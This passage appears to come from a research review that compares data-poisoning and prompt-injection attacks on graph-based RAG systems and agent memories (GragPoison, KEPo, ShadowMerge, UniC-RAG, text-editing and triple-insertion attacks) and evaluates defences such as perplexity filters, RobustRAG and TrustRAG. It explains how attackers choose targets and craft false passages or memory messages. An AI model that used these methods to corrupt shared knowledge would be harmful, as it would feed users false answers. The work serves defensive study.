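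Yingyan He's test of this point was inconclusive. With five single-question passages for each target, accuracy on the untargeted half of the questions was 4.0 points lower than without an attack. The 95% interval runs from a gain of 0.7 points to a loss of 9.1. Thirteen questions went from correct to incorrect and seven went the other way, which is compatible with ordinary variation. In another part of the study, simply restarting the system between batches changed the outcome on 8 of 72 questions. Given this variation, it is surprising that Liang and colleagues found no changes at all, although they set the model's randomness to zero and Yingyan He had no way to do so.

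### Why the two studies differ

Most of the disagreement about single-question passages disappears when the results are scored similarly. Liang and colleagues count any wrong answer as a success, and they found that PoisonedRAG succeeded between 56.8% and 63.2% of the time on LightRAG. The closest measure in the thesis is disruption, at 61.1%. The two studies used different texts, questions and models, so the close agreement is partly luck. Still, the thesis's low headline figure for this attack doesn't show that LightRAG had become much harder to poison.

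Scoring can't fully explain the gap for shared relations. The adapted attack removed the correct value from 51.3% of answers, while Liang and colleagues report GragPoison success rates between 76.8% and 94.7% on LightRAG. Several other differences could contribute to the remaining gap of at least 25 points.

The adapted attack claimed a difference in scope, and Yingyan He used claims of a recent change only in the fabricated amendments. Leaving out the claim of a recent change kept the comparison with single-question passages simple, but it removed the most effective part of GragPoison's cover narrative. Adding it back might not have raised the strict success rate, because the model might have kept the true value and called it superseded, as it did in the amendment cases.

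The questions were also different. GragPoison falsifies an early step in a chain and relies on genuine relations to lead to a wrong answer. A question that asks for a value in one table has no such chain, because the system can find the answer in a single passage, and the attacker has to compete with that passage directly. The adapted attack worked through an entity that appears in more than one part of the guidance, such as hot water, and the answer didn't necessarily depend on the relation it falsified.

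In the thesis, LightRAG also gave the model plenty of genuine text. It could include up to 20 chunks of the original documents, and with five planted passages per question, the answers cited about seven genuine references on average. Liang and colleagues gave Microsoft GraphRAG about 1,500 tokens for chunks, little more than one chunk at the larger size Microsoft recommends. Having so little room for genuine text may help explain the higher attack success rates on Microsoft GraphRAG, but it is a weaker explanation for their LightRAG results, where the software retrieved up to 60 items per question.

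One experiment in the thesis suggests that a graph may not protect against ordinary poisoning. Yingyan He switched the graph off, so that LightRAG retrieved only text chunks, and repeated the test of single-question passages on half of the questions. The system answered 53 of 75 correctly, or 71%. With the graph on, it answered at most 40% correctly against the same passages. Yingyan He draws no conclusion about the graph because the graph-free test asked each question only once, instead of three times. That difference seems unlikely to produce a gap of 30 points, though. With the graph on, the false claims could also reach the model through the descriptions of entities and relations.

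Liang and colleagues found the opposite, that false passages do more harm without a graph. The amount of text retrieved may explain the difference. Their conventional system retrieved only three chunks per question, so false text could take up much of what the model read. In the thesis, five false passages shared the context with up to 15 other chunks. This fits the earlier suggestion that some of a graph's apparent protection comes from a longer context.

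Liang and colleagues also used an older answering model, GPT-4o-mini from 2024, while the thesis used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 2026. Newer models may be better at weighing contradictory sources, but neither study tested this. Changing the answering model made little difference to KEPo's attack, but the models compared were older than DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

Yingyan He also removed the main advantage of a shared relation, which is that the same few texts can corrupt several answers. To make the two attacks' budgets equal, Yingyan He gave each one five passages for every question. This fairly compares the effect of each passage, but it can't show whether sharing lets an attacker do the same damage with less text. Most of the questions also had little to share, since only 60 of the 143 that both attacks could target involved an entity that the attack also used for another target in the same half.

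On those 60 questions, the shared-relation attack succeeded 9 times, against 11 for the single-question passages. On the other 83 it fell further behind, with 13 successes against 20. One would expect this pattern if sharing helps, but the gap in success rate differs between the two groups by about 5 points, with an interval from −9 to +19, so the difference could easily be chance.

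## Other attacks that reach many questions through shared data

GragPoison and *KEPo* both add false texts to a collection. Attackers can also change documents that are already in it, send messages to an assistant whose memory several people share, or write false links directly into a finished graph. Even without a graph, one planted text can affect many questions that have similar wording. These attacks require very different kinds of access, and for most of them there is less evidence of an effect on many questions than there is for GragPoison.

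### Rewriting passages to change one answer

Anyone can edit a public wiki, and a company may index its pages because it trusts them. *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested what an attacker could do with small edits alone.

Editing the source text can remove the true relation from the graph, whereas adding a competing relation leaves it there. If the manual states only once that the Arden pump uses seal type A, and the attacker changes A to B, the graph will contain only the false relation after the next indexing. The answering model then receives no contradictory information, so the attacker needs no cover narrative. If other pages repeat the true fact, the attacker has to edit those as well or accept a conflict.

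The targeted version of the attack starts from one question. A language model picks an entity from it, and the attacker scores every community that contains this entity:

$$V = \frac{(1+D)(1+C)}{\log(1+L)}$$

D is the number of links the entity has within the community. C is its betweenness centrality, which measures how often the shortest paths between other entities run through it. L is the length of the community summary. The attacker chooses the community with the highest score, assuming that a short summary about a central entity takes the least editing to change.

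Suppose the Arden pump has six links and a betweenness of 0.5 in a community with a 300-word summary. With natural logarithms, the score is 7 × 1.5 / 5.71, or about 1.84. A summary four times as long would lower it only to 1.48. On the usual scale from 0 to 1, betweenness can at most double the score, so the number of links matters most.

The attacker then collects the chunks from which the entity, its immediate neighbours and the relations among them were extracted. The attacker ranks these chunks by a weighted sum of the centrality of the chunk's entity (0.5), similarity to the question (0.3) and emotional tone (0.2). GPT-4o rewrites the top few, and the changes enter the graph when the software rebuilds it.

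All of this requires measuring the graph, although Wen and colleagues assume that the attacker can't see it. An attacker could build a substitute graph from the same public documents, but Wen and colleagues don't explain whether they did this in their tests.

They ran the attack on Microsoft GraphRAG with three documents: *The Little Prince* and the Wikipedia articles on the 2007–2008 financial crisis and the Japanese asset price bubble. GPT-4o wrote 20 to 30 multi-hop questions for each document, and a language model judged whether each answer had changed as the attacker intended. The success rates were 93.1%, 89.5% and 91.2%, respectively, averaging 91.3%. PoisonedRAG averaged 70.4% on the same documents. The comparison didn't include GragPoison, so the results can't show whether editing works better than planting shared relations.

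Wen and colleagues report testing on 20 to 30 questions, so each question is worth 3 to 5 percentage points. A single run over that many questions cannot produce rates of 89.5% or 91.2%. They may have averaged several runs or used a different number of questions.

The 48-word edit they report alongside the 93.1% is the smallest they made to *The Little Prince*. Their edits averaged 155 words in that book, 325 in the article on the financial crisis and 334 in the one on the asset bubble. The share of the text they report changing is also doubtful. They give the length of *The Little Prince* as 94,496 words, but the book has about 17,000 words in English, so their figure may be a count of characters. If it is, 48 words are about 0.3% of the book, several times the share they report.

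Most of the effect came from a few chunks. Rewriting only the top-ranked chunk succeeded 55.8% of the time, rewriting two succeeded 81.3% of the time, and rewriting three 91.2%, with little gain after that. Weighting the three signals equally worked almost as well, at 89.8%, although Wen and colleagues credit the extra weight on graph structure. Using a single signal worked much less well, at 65.3% for graph structure, 58.2% for similarity and 51.7% for tone.

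The rewritten chunks and the summaries built from them are shared data, because the software can use them for any later question about the same entities. Wen and colleagues measured each edit's effect only on the question it was made for, so an effect on other questions is only implied.

The attack also doesn't look for edits that serve several questions at once. If 25 questions about the financial crisis each needed a separate edit of average length, the attacker would have to change about 8,100 words, or a fifth of the article by the paper's count. An attacker who first looked for shared relations, as GragPoison does, would probably need far fewer changes.

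### Editing pronouns to damage the whole graph

Wen and colleagues' second attack, which they call universal, lowers accuracy in general rather than targeting particular questions. It works by making it harder to tell which entity a word refers to.

Suppose the manual states that seal type A fits the Arden pump, and the next sentence begins "It lasts 2,000 operating hours." The extracting model must link "It" to the seal. If an attacker replaces "It" with "The unit", the model may attach the 2,000 hours to the pump or create a new entity called "unit". Either error breaks the path from the pump to the seal to the replacement interval, although the page still reads normally and contains no obviously false claim.

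The attacker has a language model find such references in each chunk and propose small rewrites that make them vaguer. To choose among the rewrites, the attacker extracts entities and relations from both versions of the chunk and calculates

$$I = 0.25\,S_{\text{entity}} + 0.25\,S_{\text{relation}} + 0.5\,(1 - S_{\text{vec}})$$

The first two terms measure how much the extracted entities and relations differ between the versions, and S_vec is the similarity of the two versions' embeddings. The rewrite with the highest score replaces the original. The attacker must be able to edit text throughout the collection but does not need access to the finished graph.

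Wen and colleagues say the last term is meant to keep a rewrite's meaning close to the original, but the printed formula gives less similar rewrites a higher score. If they ran it as printed, some of the edits may have changed facts as well as references.

One attack changed 32 words in *The Little Prince* and 60 in the Wikipedia article on the Russo-Ukrainian War. Accuracy fell from 95% to 50% on Microsoft GraphRAG and from 90% to 45% on LightRAG. The paper doesn't specify which document these figures come from or how many questions were tested. Every figure is a multiple of 5%, which would fit a test with 20 questions. In that case, correct answers fell from 19 to 10 on Microsoft GraphRAG and from 18 to 9 on LightRAG.

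They also compared the graphs before and after the edits.

| System and document | Entities, before → after | Original entities still present | Original relations still present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft GraphRAG, war article | 347 → 327 | 56% | 28% |
| Microsoft GraphRAG, *The Little Prince* | 104 → 97 | 58% | 35% |
| LightRAG, war article | 436 → 405 | 43% | 14% |
| LightRAG, *The Little Prince* | 163 → 131 | 39% | 23% |

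Another measure, the Jaccard similarity, divides the number of items in both graphs by the number in at least one of them. In Microsoft GraphRAG's graph of the war article, about 105 of the 379 original relations remained, and the two graphs together had about 664 different relations, so the similarity was 0.16. The similarity ranged from 0.08 to 0.21 across the four pairs of graphs.

Some of this loss is probably ordinary variation between runs, since language models often extract somewhat different entities and relations from the same text the second time. It is hard to believe that changing 60 words in the war article caused the entire loss of about 274 relations. Wen and colleagues report no second graph of the unedited text for comparison.

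The entity counts don't fit their explanation well either. If the edits split one entity into several, the graph should gain entities, but the number fell in all four cases. The edits may have made the model rename or drop entities more often than split them.

Variation between graphs is unlikely to explain the fall in accuracy to 50% or 45%, even with only 20 questions. Replacing words with synonyms also meant building a new graph from altered text, and accuracy was still 85% on both systems.

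This attack affected many questions at once in the tests, but the attacker can't control what the wrong answers are. An accuracy score also doesn't distinguish false answers from refusals.

### Planting a false relation in a memory that users share

Some AI agents (language models that carry out tasks with software tools) keep a memory of earlier conversations. A graph-based memory builds its graph from users' messages instead of documents. When several people share the memory, one person's message can change the answer another gets. For example, a team of technicians might share an assistant that remembers which parts they have fitted to each pump.

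*ShadowMerge* (Luo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that needs only one message from an ordinary account. The attacker can't see or edit the memory graph, but must share a memory with the victim, foresee a question the victim will ask, and know its correct answer, perhaps from public sources.

Luo and colleagues describe the attack with three terms:

- The anchor is the entity through which a question leads into the graph, such as the Arden pump.
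- A relation channel is the set of relation names around the anchor that the memory software treats as equivalent or retrieves together. "Uses seal" and "is fitted with seal" would probably be in the same channel.
- A conflicting value is an entity or value at the other end that contradicts the true one, such as seal type B.

If the true relation is (a, r⁺, v⁺), the attacker plants a relation with the same anchor:

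$$(a,\, r^-,\, v^-), \qquad r^- \in \mathcal{C}_a(r^+), \quad v^- \neq v^+$$

Here a is the anchor, r⁺ and r⁻ are relation names, v⁺ and v⁻ are values, and 𝒞ₐ(r⁺) is the channel of the true relation. This is a competing relation, with the condition on the kind of link stated explicitly.

As with GragPoison, the software has to extract the false relation, attach it in the right place and retrieve it. The attacker prepares for this with public tools that imitate the memory software:

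1. The attacker chooses an anchor from the target question. A good anchor comes up in many similar questions and has a name that the software is unlikely to confuse with another entity's.
2. The attacker chooses a relation name that the software should place in the same channel as the true one, and a plausible value that contradicts the true value.
3. The attacker searches for a natural-sounding message from which the software should extract this relation. The message should match the target question well and unrelated questions poorly.

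Writing a message costs about half a US cent at GPT-4o's prices, not counting the work of testing it.

The main tests used Mem0, an open-source memory framework. GPT-5.5 extracted the relations and answered the questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the answers. The tasks came from PubMedQA (questions about medical research), WebShop (choosing products) and ToolEmu (simulated tasks with risky tools, such as bank transfers). An attack counted as successful if the agent gave the attacker's chosen answer and, on ToolEmu, also called the tool with matching inputs.

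The comparison included a plain false claim and MINJA, an earlier attack on agents' memories. It also included GragPoison, adapted to use one message to state the false relation and up to three to support it.

| Attack | Messages | PubMedQA | WebShop | ToolEmu | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain false claim | 1 | 35.0% | 44.1% | 7.6% | 28.9% |
| MINJA, adapted | 1 | 15.5% | 72.5% | 0.0% | 29.3% |
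| GragPoison, adapted | up to 4 | 13.0% | 62.5% | 55.0% | 43.5% |
| ShadowMerge | 1 | 94.5% | 90.0% | 97.0% | 93.8% |

The adapted GragPoison did far worse than the original did on Microsoft GraphRAG. The adapted version had at most half the usual number of texts for each relation, and Liang and colleagues designed the attack for document collections. The comparison is therefore evidence that GragPoison doesn't transfer easily to agents' memories, but weaker evidence that ShadowMerge is a stronger attack in general.

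Luo and colleagues also recorded the stage at which the attacks failed. ShadowMerge's false relation entered the right part of the graph 95.8% of the time, and the software retrieved it 94.8% of the time. The attack succeeded 93.8% of the time overall, so the agent gave the attacker's answer in about 99% of the cases where it received the false relation. For the adapted GragPoison, the software retrieved false material 57.9% of the time, and the attack succeeded in about three-quarters of those cases.

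A rate of 99% is very high compared with the result of Yingyan He's building-regulations test, in which LightRAG cited the false passage every time but seldom adopted only that passage's value. Part of the difference may be that the agents were instructed to use relevant evidence from the shared memory. The false relation also had little true material to compete with, because each test started with a memory built from 20 unrelated messages and one genuine message about the anchor. The software then retrieved up to ten relations for each question.

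In such a small memory, a false relation may not need the supporting relations that GragPoison relies on. On a subset of 30 attacks, doubling the number of unrelated messages to 40 lowered the success rate only from 91.3% to 90.0%. But a team that had used its assistant for a year could have thousands of messages, dozens of them about the Arden pump, and the tests don't cover a memory close to that size.

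On that subset, replacing any one of the attacker's three steps with a simpler version lowered success to between 54% and 57%. Switching the memory framework had a smaller effect. The attack succeeded on 80% of the ToolEmu questions with Graphiti, compared with 92% with Mem0, because the false relation more often failed to attach to the right anchor in Graphiti.

Luo and colleagues built each message for one target question, then scored it on five questions "related" to that target, so the 565 results come from only 113 attacks. They don't specify whether the five were different questions, rewordings or repeats. All five had the same chosen answer, which suggests they were close variants, since an attacker is unlikely to want the same wrong answer, such as "no" or a particular product, for five different questions.

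The tests therefore didn't measure whether one message can corrupt several different answers, as GragPoison's shared relations can. It probably can, because the first step favours anchors that many questions bring up.

Luo and colleagues tested only one input-side defence, though they conclude that existing ones are insufficient. They had a language model reword the attacker's message before the memory stored it, and the attack's average success rate was 91.3% both with and without the rewording. Rewording lowered success by 10 points on WebShop but raised it by 2 on PubMedQA and 8 on ToolEmu. The unchanged average is unsurprising, because a faithful rewording still links the same pump to the same false seal. They didn't test a filter that blocks suspicious messages.

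### Adding false links to a finished graph

Some question-answering systems use a graph that people have already built, such as Wikidata, which the public can edit. An attacker who can edit the graph can add a false relation directly, without relying on a language model to extract it from a text. In *RAG Safety*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied attackers who insert triples, which are relations written as two entities and the link between them.

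Their attacker can read the graph and add a few triples for each question, but can't delete any. The attacker doesn't know the correct answer and can't see the retrieval software or the system's responses. Every inserted triple must use entities and relation types that the graph already has, because new ones would be easier to notice.

A language model proposes plausible wrong answers, which the attacker matches to entities in the graph. A second model, trained on the graph, suggests chains of relations that could answer the question. The attacker then adds the triples needed to complete a chain between the question's subject and the wrong answer. In Zhao and colleagues' example, one added link between Manchester and England leads a system to answer that the film *Manchester by the Sea* was shot in the United Kingdom.

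They tested four systems on two sets of questions. The systems retrieved at least one inserted triple for more than 90% of the attacked questions, but the answering model didn't always use it. Models that were better at reasoning over graphs were also more sensitive to the false triples. A model that carefully follows chains of triples will also follow a false chain unless it has reason to doubt a link.

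The attack has a separate budget of triples for each question and doesn't look for relations that several questions share. The software can still use an inserted triple to answer any later question, so one triple could affect as many answers as a relation that GragPoison plants.

Research on poisoning knowledge graphs is older than graph-based RAG. Earlier attacks often targeted knowledge-graph embeddings, which represent each entity and relation as a list of numbers and use these lists to predict missing facts. In one common design, adding the numbers for the pump to those for "uses seal" should give numbers close to those for the right seal. Because every prediction about the pump uses the same list, false triples in the training data can also change predictions about facts the attacker never touched. Luo and colleagues cite Zhang and colleagues' *Data Poisoning Attack against Knowledge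 Graph Embedding* (2019) as an early example. They also cite work by Bhardwaj and colleagues (2021) that exploits patterns among relations. Luo and colleagues note that such attacks usually assume more control than an ordinary user has, such as the ability to edit the graph or influence training.

### Grouping questions by their wording

An attack can also reach many questions without a graph. *UniC-RAG* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attacks conventional RAG by grouping target questions with similar embeddings and writing one text for each group.

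Grouping questions by similar wording often produces different groups from grouping them by the facts they depend on. "Which tool removes the seal on the Arden pump?" and "Which tool removes the seal on the Corley pump?" are almost identical, but they share no relation if the pumps use different seals and tools. The question about the Arden pump's lubricant is worded less like either of them, but it depends on the same seal relation as the first. UniC-RAG would probably group the two questions about tools, while GragPoison would group the two about the Arden pump.

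A false fact about the Arden pump's seal can't make the answer about the Corley pump wrong. Geng and colleagues avoid this problem with prompt injection, which means hiding an instruction in material that a model reads. In their tests, every planted text told the model to give the same response to any question, such as a link to a particular website or a refusal to answer. They note that an attacker could plant false information instead, but they didn't test that, and the attacker would again need a fact that all the questions in a group share.

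Each planted text has two parts, like PoisonedRAG's passages. The attacker adjusts the part that gets the text retrieved, to maximise the average similarity to the questions in the group:

$$\max_{P}\ \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{q \in C} \text{sim}\big(h(P),\, h(q)\big)$$

C is the group of questions and P is the planted text. GragPoison's objective for a competing relation has almost the same form, with the same h and sim, but it sums over the questions that depend on one relation.

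This adjustment requires access to the retriever's parameters, which GragPoison's attacker doesn't need. The requirement is plausible because many retrievers are public. The attacker doesn't need to see the collection or access the answering model.

The groups also need to be about the same size. K-means, a standard clustering method, put 54 of the questions into two large groups, and the attack succeeded on only 52.1% of them. Geng and colleagues instead start each group with a random question and keep adding the most similar remaining question until the group reaches its quota. They then put each leftover question in the group it most resembles.

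They attacked 500 questions with 100 texts, or five questions per text, in four collections of 3.7 to 47.8 million texts. An attack succeeded if the response contained the attacker's link. The table gives the results with 20 passages retrieved per question. For comparison, the last column shows an adapted version of Jamming, an attack by Shafran and colleagues that uses a separate text for each question and repeats the question in it.

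| Collection | 100 texts, random groups | 100 texts, similar questions grouped | 500 texts, one per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 56.2% | 87.4% | 99.6% |
| HotpotQA | 86.4% | 92.2% | 100.0% |
| MS-MARCO | 48.6% | 78.0% | 92.0% |
| Wikipedia | 48.6% | 77.0% | 96.8% |

Grouping similar questions raised attack success by about 30 points over random grouping in three of the collections. On HotpotQA, random groups also did well, probably because the retriever fetched a planted text for nearly every question regardless of how the questions were grouped. Compared with using separate texts for each question, grouping cut the number of planted texts by four-fifths but lowered success by 8 to 20 points.

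The success rate averaged 81.2% over all four collections, with 5, 10 or 20 passages retrieved. The abstract gives a success rate of "over 90%" against up to 2,000 questions, but only HotpotQA reached that level in the main test. Success also varied with the type of instruction. On HotpotQA it was 81% to 99% for links and 85% to 98% for refusals, but 46% to 73% for harmful computer commands.

UniC-RAG provides the clearest evidence in this section that an attack can affect many questions, because Geng and colleagues planted all the texts together and measured hundreds of answers. But the result doesn't show that one false fact can do the same. A user is also more likely to notice an unexpected link than a wrong seal type.

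Retrieving more passages doesn't weaken UniC-RAG. When the system retrieved 30 to 50 passages, it was more likely to fetch a planted text, and the attack's success rate stayed above 95% on HotpotQA. Every planted text carries the same instruction, so a text written for one group of questions can also work on a question from another group. PoisonedRAG's false passages, by contrast, have little effect on questions other than the one they were written for.

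Rewording the users' questions before retrieval showed that the attack depends partly on similar wording. With 20 passages, its success rate fell from 78.0% to 58.2% on MS-MARCO and by 5 to 7 points on Natural Questions and Wikipedia, but did not fall on HotpotQA. A false relation in a graph should be less sensitive to rewording, since the answer to a question about the Arden pump's seal still depends on which seal the pump uses.

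## Defences that examine wording and answers

Rewording users' questions weakened UniC-RAG on three of the four collections. Liang and colleagues tested the same defence against GragPoison, along with whether perplexity, the model's own knowledge or a comparison of several answers could expose the attack. None of these defences helped much. The attacker in these tests could see the graph and any wrong answer counted as a success, so without a defence the attack succeeded on 81.1% to 98.2% of questions, depending on the dataset.

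### Rephrasing the question

Rephrasing a question helps if the poisoning text depends on the attacker predicting the question's exact wording. Liang and colleagues had GPT-4o rephrase each question five times and averaged the attack's success rate over the five versions. The rate fell by 2.9 percentage points on the medical questions and 1.5 on MuSiQue, and did not change on the geographic or cyber-security questions. The average reduction is 1.1 points, although they report about 2 in their discussion. Each dataset has about 300 questions, so even the largest reduction is only about nine questions.

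Local search selects the Arden pump however a technician words a question about its seal, and the false relation is still attached to the pump. GragPoison also copies the wording of the shared relation rather than that of any one question, so rephrasing the question does little to disrupt the attack.

*KEPo* tested rephrasing as a defence against its own attack, with GPT-4o judging whether each response supported the attacker's chosen answer. The attack's success rate fell from 41.6% to 41.3% on the story questions and from 43.3% to 43.2% on the medical ones.

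*KEPo* also tested two defences against hidden instructions. One adds a trusted instruction telling the model to disregard any commands in the retrieved text. The other removes commands and out-of-place phrases from that text. Neither lowered the attack's success by more than 0.6 points, which is unsurprising because an invented history of a pump's seal contains no commands. The results show that these defences don't apply to this kind of attack, but they are little evidence of how hard it is to detect by other means.

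The attack's success rates without a defence match *KEPo*'s results for global search on nano-GraphRAG, so the tests seem to leave out local search. In local search, the attack succeeded on 70.3% of the story questions and 63.2% of the medical ones.

### Measuring how predictable the text is

An operator could try to remove poisoning text before indexing it. Liang and colleagues tested a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. They expected poisoning text to score higher than genuine text, citing earlier findings of higher perplexity in machine-written text. One could as easily expect the reverse, since language models tend to choose likely words.

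They measured how well the scores separated the two kinds of text by the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned passage scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUC} = P\big(s(p) > s(c)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}P\big(s(p) = s(c)\big)$$

Here s is the perplexity score, p is a poisoned passage and c is a clean one. An AUC of 1 means every poisoned passage scores above every clean one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUC was 0.53 for text written by GPT-4o and 0.68 for text written by the small Llama model.

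For the Llama text, catching 80% of the poisoned passages also meant flagging 60% of the clean ones. In a collection of 10,000 clean passages and 100 poisoned ones, those rates would flag 6,000 clean passages and 80 poisoned ones.

| | Clean | Poisoned | Poisoned share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole collection | 10,000 | 100 | 1.0% |
| Flagged | 6,000 | 80 | 1.3% |
| Not flagged | 4,000 | 20 | 0.5% |

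A reviewer would have to read 6,080 flagged passages to find 80 poisoned ones. Reading the same number at random would turn up about 60. Deleting everything the filter flagged would remove most of the manual and still leave a fifth of the poison.

The remaining fifth could still do some damage. GragPoison normally writes three versions of each false relation and five supporting texts. If each text has a 20% chance of escaping the filter, independently of the others, at least one version of the relation escapes 49% of the time. But on average only one of the supporting texts would escape, and the attack depends heavily on them. Deleting the flagged passages might therefore weaken GragPoison considerably, but few operators would accept the drawbacks.

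The test has two problems. Liang and colleagues write that they computed perplexity with cl100k_base, but this is a tokeniser, which splits text into tokens and doesn't assign them probabilities, so it isn't clear which language model produced the scores. The clean passages also came from the test datasets, two of which the researchers built from templates, so the filter might do better or worse on ordinary documents.

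Scoring each passage alone also ignores whether it contradicts the rest of the collection. A sentence that assigns the wrong seal to a pump can still be fluent. Conditional perplexity would reveal the contradiction, but it would also be high for genuine updates, and KEPo's histories are designed to lower it.

Small edits to genuine documents may be even harder to detect, because most of the wording stays the same. Wen and colleagues report that state-of-the-art defences failed to detect their edits.

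### Letting the model use its own knowledge

Microsoft GraphRAG's standard instructions tell the answering model to leave out information that its sources don't support. This could stop the model from using what it learned in training to correct a false claim. Liang and colleagues removed part of these instructions and ran the attack again. The attack's success rate fell by 5.8 points on the medical questions, 2.2 on the geographic ones, 2.1 on MuSiQue and 0.9 on the cyber-security ones.

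They suggest that the model may have less information than the collection on some questions, and that the system favours retrieved text even when the model knows the answer. The cover narrative further encourages this by dating the false change after the model's training data ends.

Liang and colleagues let the model use its own knowledge but didn't ask it to check the retrieved text against that knowledge. They left this out because they expected the system to rely on the collection rather than on knowledge it couldn't verify. A system that explicitly compares the two might resist the attack better, at least on well-known subjects.

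They also considered software that detects fake news, but didn't test it. In their view it relies on outside sources such as Wikipedia, which would be of little use for a company's private manuals.

### Comparing several answers

If the model's input contains conflicting false and genuine text, its reasoning might vary between answers. To test this, Liang and colleagues generated three answers to each question from the same retrieved material. They raised the model's temperature, which controls how much its output varies, from 0 to 0.3. Another language model then compared the reasoning in the three answers, treating disagreement as a sign of poisoning.

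The check stopped roughly 10% of attacks on the geographic and medical questions and none on the cyber-security questions. When an attack failed, the reasoning in the three answers was usually similar, so the check seems to raise few false alarms.

Repeating a question doesn't give the model any new evidence. All three answers draw on the same false relation, and the cover narrative has already explained away its conflict with the true one. Suppose the poisoned material leads the model to the same wrong answer with probability p each time, and the three attempts are independent. The probability that all three agree on the wrong answer is

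$$p^3$$

This is 13% when p is 0.5, 73% when p is 0.9 and 94% when p is 0.98. The check therefore works worst against the most reliable attacks. That fits the results, since GragPoison succeeded most often on the cyber-security questions, where the check caught nothing.

Less reliable attacks should be easier to catch, but the operator would have to generate two extra answers and run a comparison for every question.

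### Answering from separate passages

Comparing answers is more informative if each answer comes from different evidence. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea in RobustRAG, a defence for ordinary RAG. In the basic version, the model answers the question from each retrieved passage separately, or outputs "I don't know". A planted passage can then directly affect only one answer.

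The software next has to combine answers that may be worded differently. In one version, it extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one. It keeps the keywords whose count is at least

$$\mu = \min(\alpha n,\ \beta)$$

where n is the number of answers other than "I don't know". For short answers, Xiang and colleagues set α to 0.2 and β to 3. The model then answers the question again from the surviving keywords alone, without seeing the passages. Another version combines the probabilities that the model gives each possible next token instead of counting keywords.

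Suppose someone asks which seal the Arden pump uses, and the software retrieves ten passages. Seven give seal type A, a planted one gives seal type B, and two give no usable answer. With eight usable answers, μ is 1.6, so the software keeps seal type A, which has a count of 7, and discards seal type B, which has a count of 1.

This design makes it possible to prove, for some questions, that planting up to a certain number of passages cannot change the outcome. The proof is simplest for multiple-choice questions, where the most common answer wins. If the attacker controls k′ passages and the leading answer among the remaining genuine passages is ahead by more than k′ votes, the attacker can't overturn it. This holds even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works.

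Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG on 100 questions from each of several sets, with ten passages per question, one of them malicious. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG with a small Mistral model answered 71% correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for ordinary RAG. For 38% of the questions, its answer was provably correct whatever the malicious passage contained. Under the PoisonedRAG attack, it reduced the share of questions that got the attacker's answer from 80% to 15%. Answers took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long.

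The guarantee requires useful genuine passages to outnumber malicious ones, and it no longer held when five of the ten passages were malicious. GragPoison normally plants eight texts for each false relation. For the guarantee to hold, the manual would need at least nine useful passages about the pump's seal, and the software would have to retrieve them all.

### Why separate passages don't suit multi-hop questions

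Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG only on questions that a single passage can answer. Finding out which tool removes the Arden pump's seal requires both the page about the pump and the page about the seal, so the model should reply "I don't know" when given either page alone.

A supporting text from GragPoison can contain both steps, linking the pump to the false seal and the false seal to a tool. If no other passage produces an answer, n is 1 and μ falls to 0.2, so the only keywords kept are the attacker's. In that case, separating the passages removes the genuine answer and leaves the false one.

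There is some evidence that separation harms multi-hop answers even without an attack. In *TrustRAG*, Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared RobustRAG with their own defence. With a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model, RobustRAG lowered accuracy on HotpotQA, which contains many multi-hop questions, from 78% to 54%. The model scored 57% without retrieval. Accuracy fell by 12 points on Natural Questions and 10 points on MS-MARCO.

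Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting a multi-hop question into single steps and applying RobustRAG to each. The software would first look up which seal the pump uses, then which tool removes that seal. This connects the two pages, but the true seal still has to appear in more passages than the false one.

### Why the guarantee breaks in a graph

Liang and colleagues argue that defences such as RobustRAG and TrustRAG don't apply directly to a graph, because its context mixes entities, relations, summaries and original text. Neither they nor *KEPo* ran either defence on a graph. Their argument is strong against RobustRAG's guarantee, which depends on how many retrieved items the attacker can influence.

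In ordinary RAG, one planted passage is one retrieved item at most. In a graph, the language model may use the same passage in several items. If Sᵢ is the set of documents that contributed to item i, and D\* is the set of planted documents, the number of items the attacker can influence is

$$k' = \left|\{\,i : S_i \cap D^* \neq \varnothing\,\}\right|$$

Suppose one false page about the Arden pump contributes to the pump's description, seal type B's description, the relation between them and a community summary. If the software retrieves ten items, including these four and the page's original text, the attacker has influenced half of them. Answering from each item separately doesn't help, because the false claim was copied into the first four before anyone asked the question.

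An operator could restore the guarantee by dividing the documents into groups, building a separate graph from each, and combining the graphs' answers. One planted page could then affect only one graph. However, each graph would need both the page about the pump and the page about the seal to answer the question. If the manual states each fact only once, at most one graph can answer, and its answer can't outvote a wrong one from another graph. This approach would suit a collection that repeats its important facts in many independent documents.

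### Clustering and filtering passages

TrustRAG tries to remove poisoned passages before the model answers. Passages that an attacker writes for the same question tend to have very similar embeddings, especially if each one repeats the question. TrustRAG uses K-means to divide the retrieved passages into two clusters and checks whether either is unusually tight. It also measures how much the passages' wording overlaps, to avoid discarding genuine passages that share a cluster with a single false one.

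In the second stage, the model writes down what it already knows about the question. It compares this with the remaining passages, discards material that seems irrelevant or contradictory, and chooses the more reliable source for its answer.

Zhou and colleagues tested each stage against one PoisonedRAG passage per question, again with the 12-billion-parameter Mistral model. The first four rows show the share of questions on which the attack produced the attacker's answer.

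| | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 68% | 51% | 43% |
| RobustRAG, keyword version | 27% | 9% | 9% |
| TrustRAG, clustering only | 54% | 40% | 44% |
| TrustRAG, both stages | 13% | 11% | 12% |
| Model's accuracy without retrieval | 57% | 70% | 70% |

Clustering did little because a single poisoned passage doesn't form a cluster, and Zhou and colleagues designed the first stage to leave such passages for the second. Most of the protection therefore came from comparing the passages with the model's own knowledge. Without any documents, the model could answer more than half of the questions, as the last row shows, but it couldn't answer any about the Arden pump.

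PoisonedRAG's passages also state false claims without explaining why they differ from what the model learned in training. GragPoison and KEPo present their false claims as later developments, which don't necessarily contradict what the model learned. TrustRAG's second stage might still reject these claims, but its success against claims without this framing doesn't show that it would.

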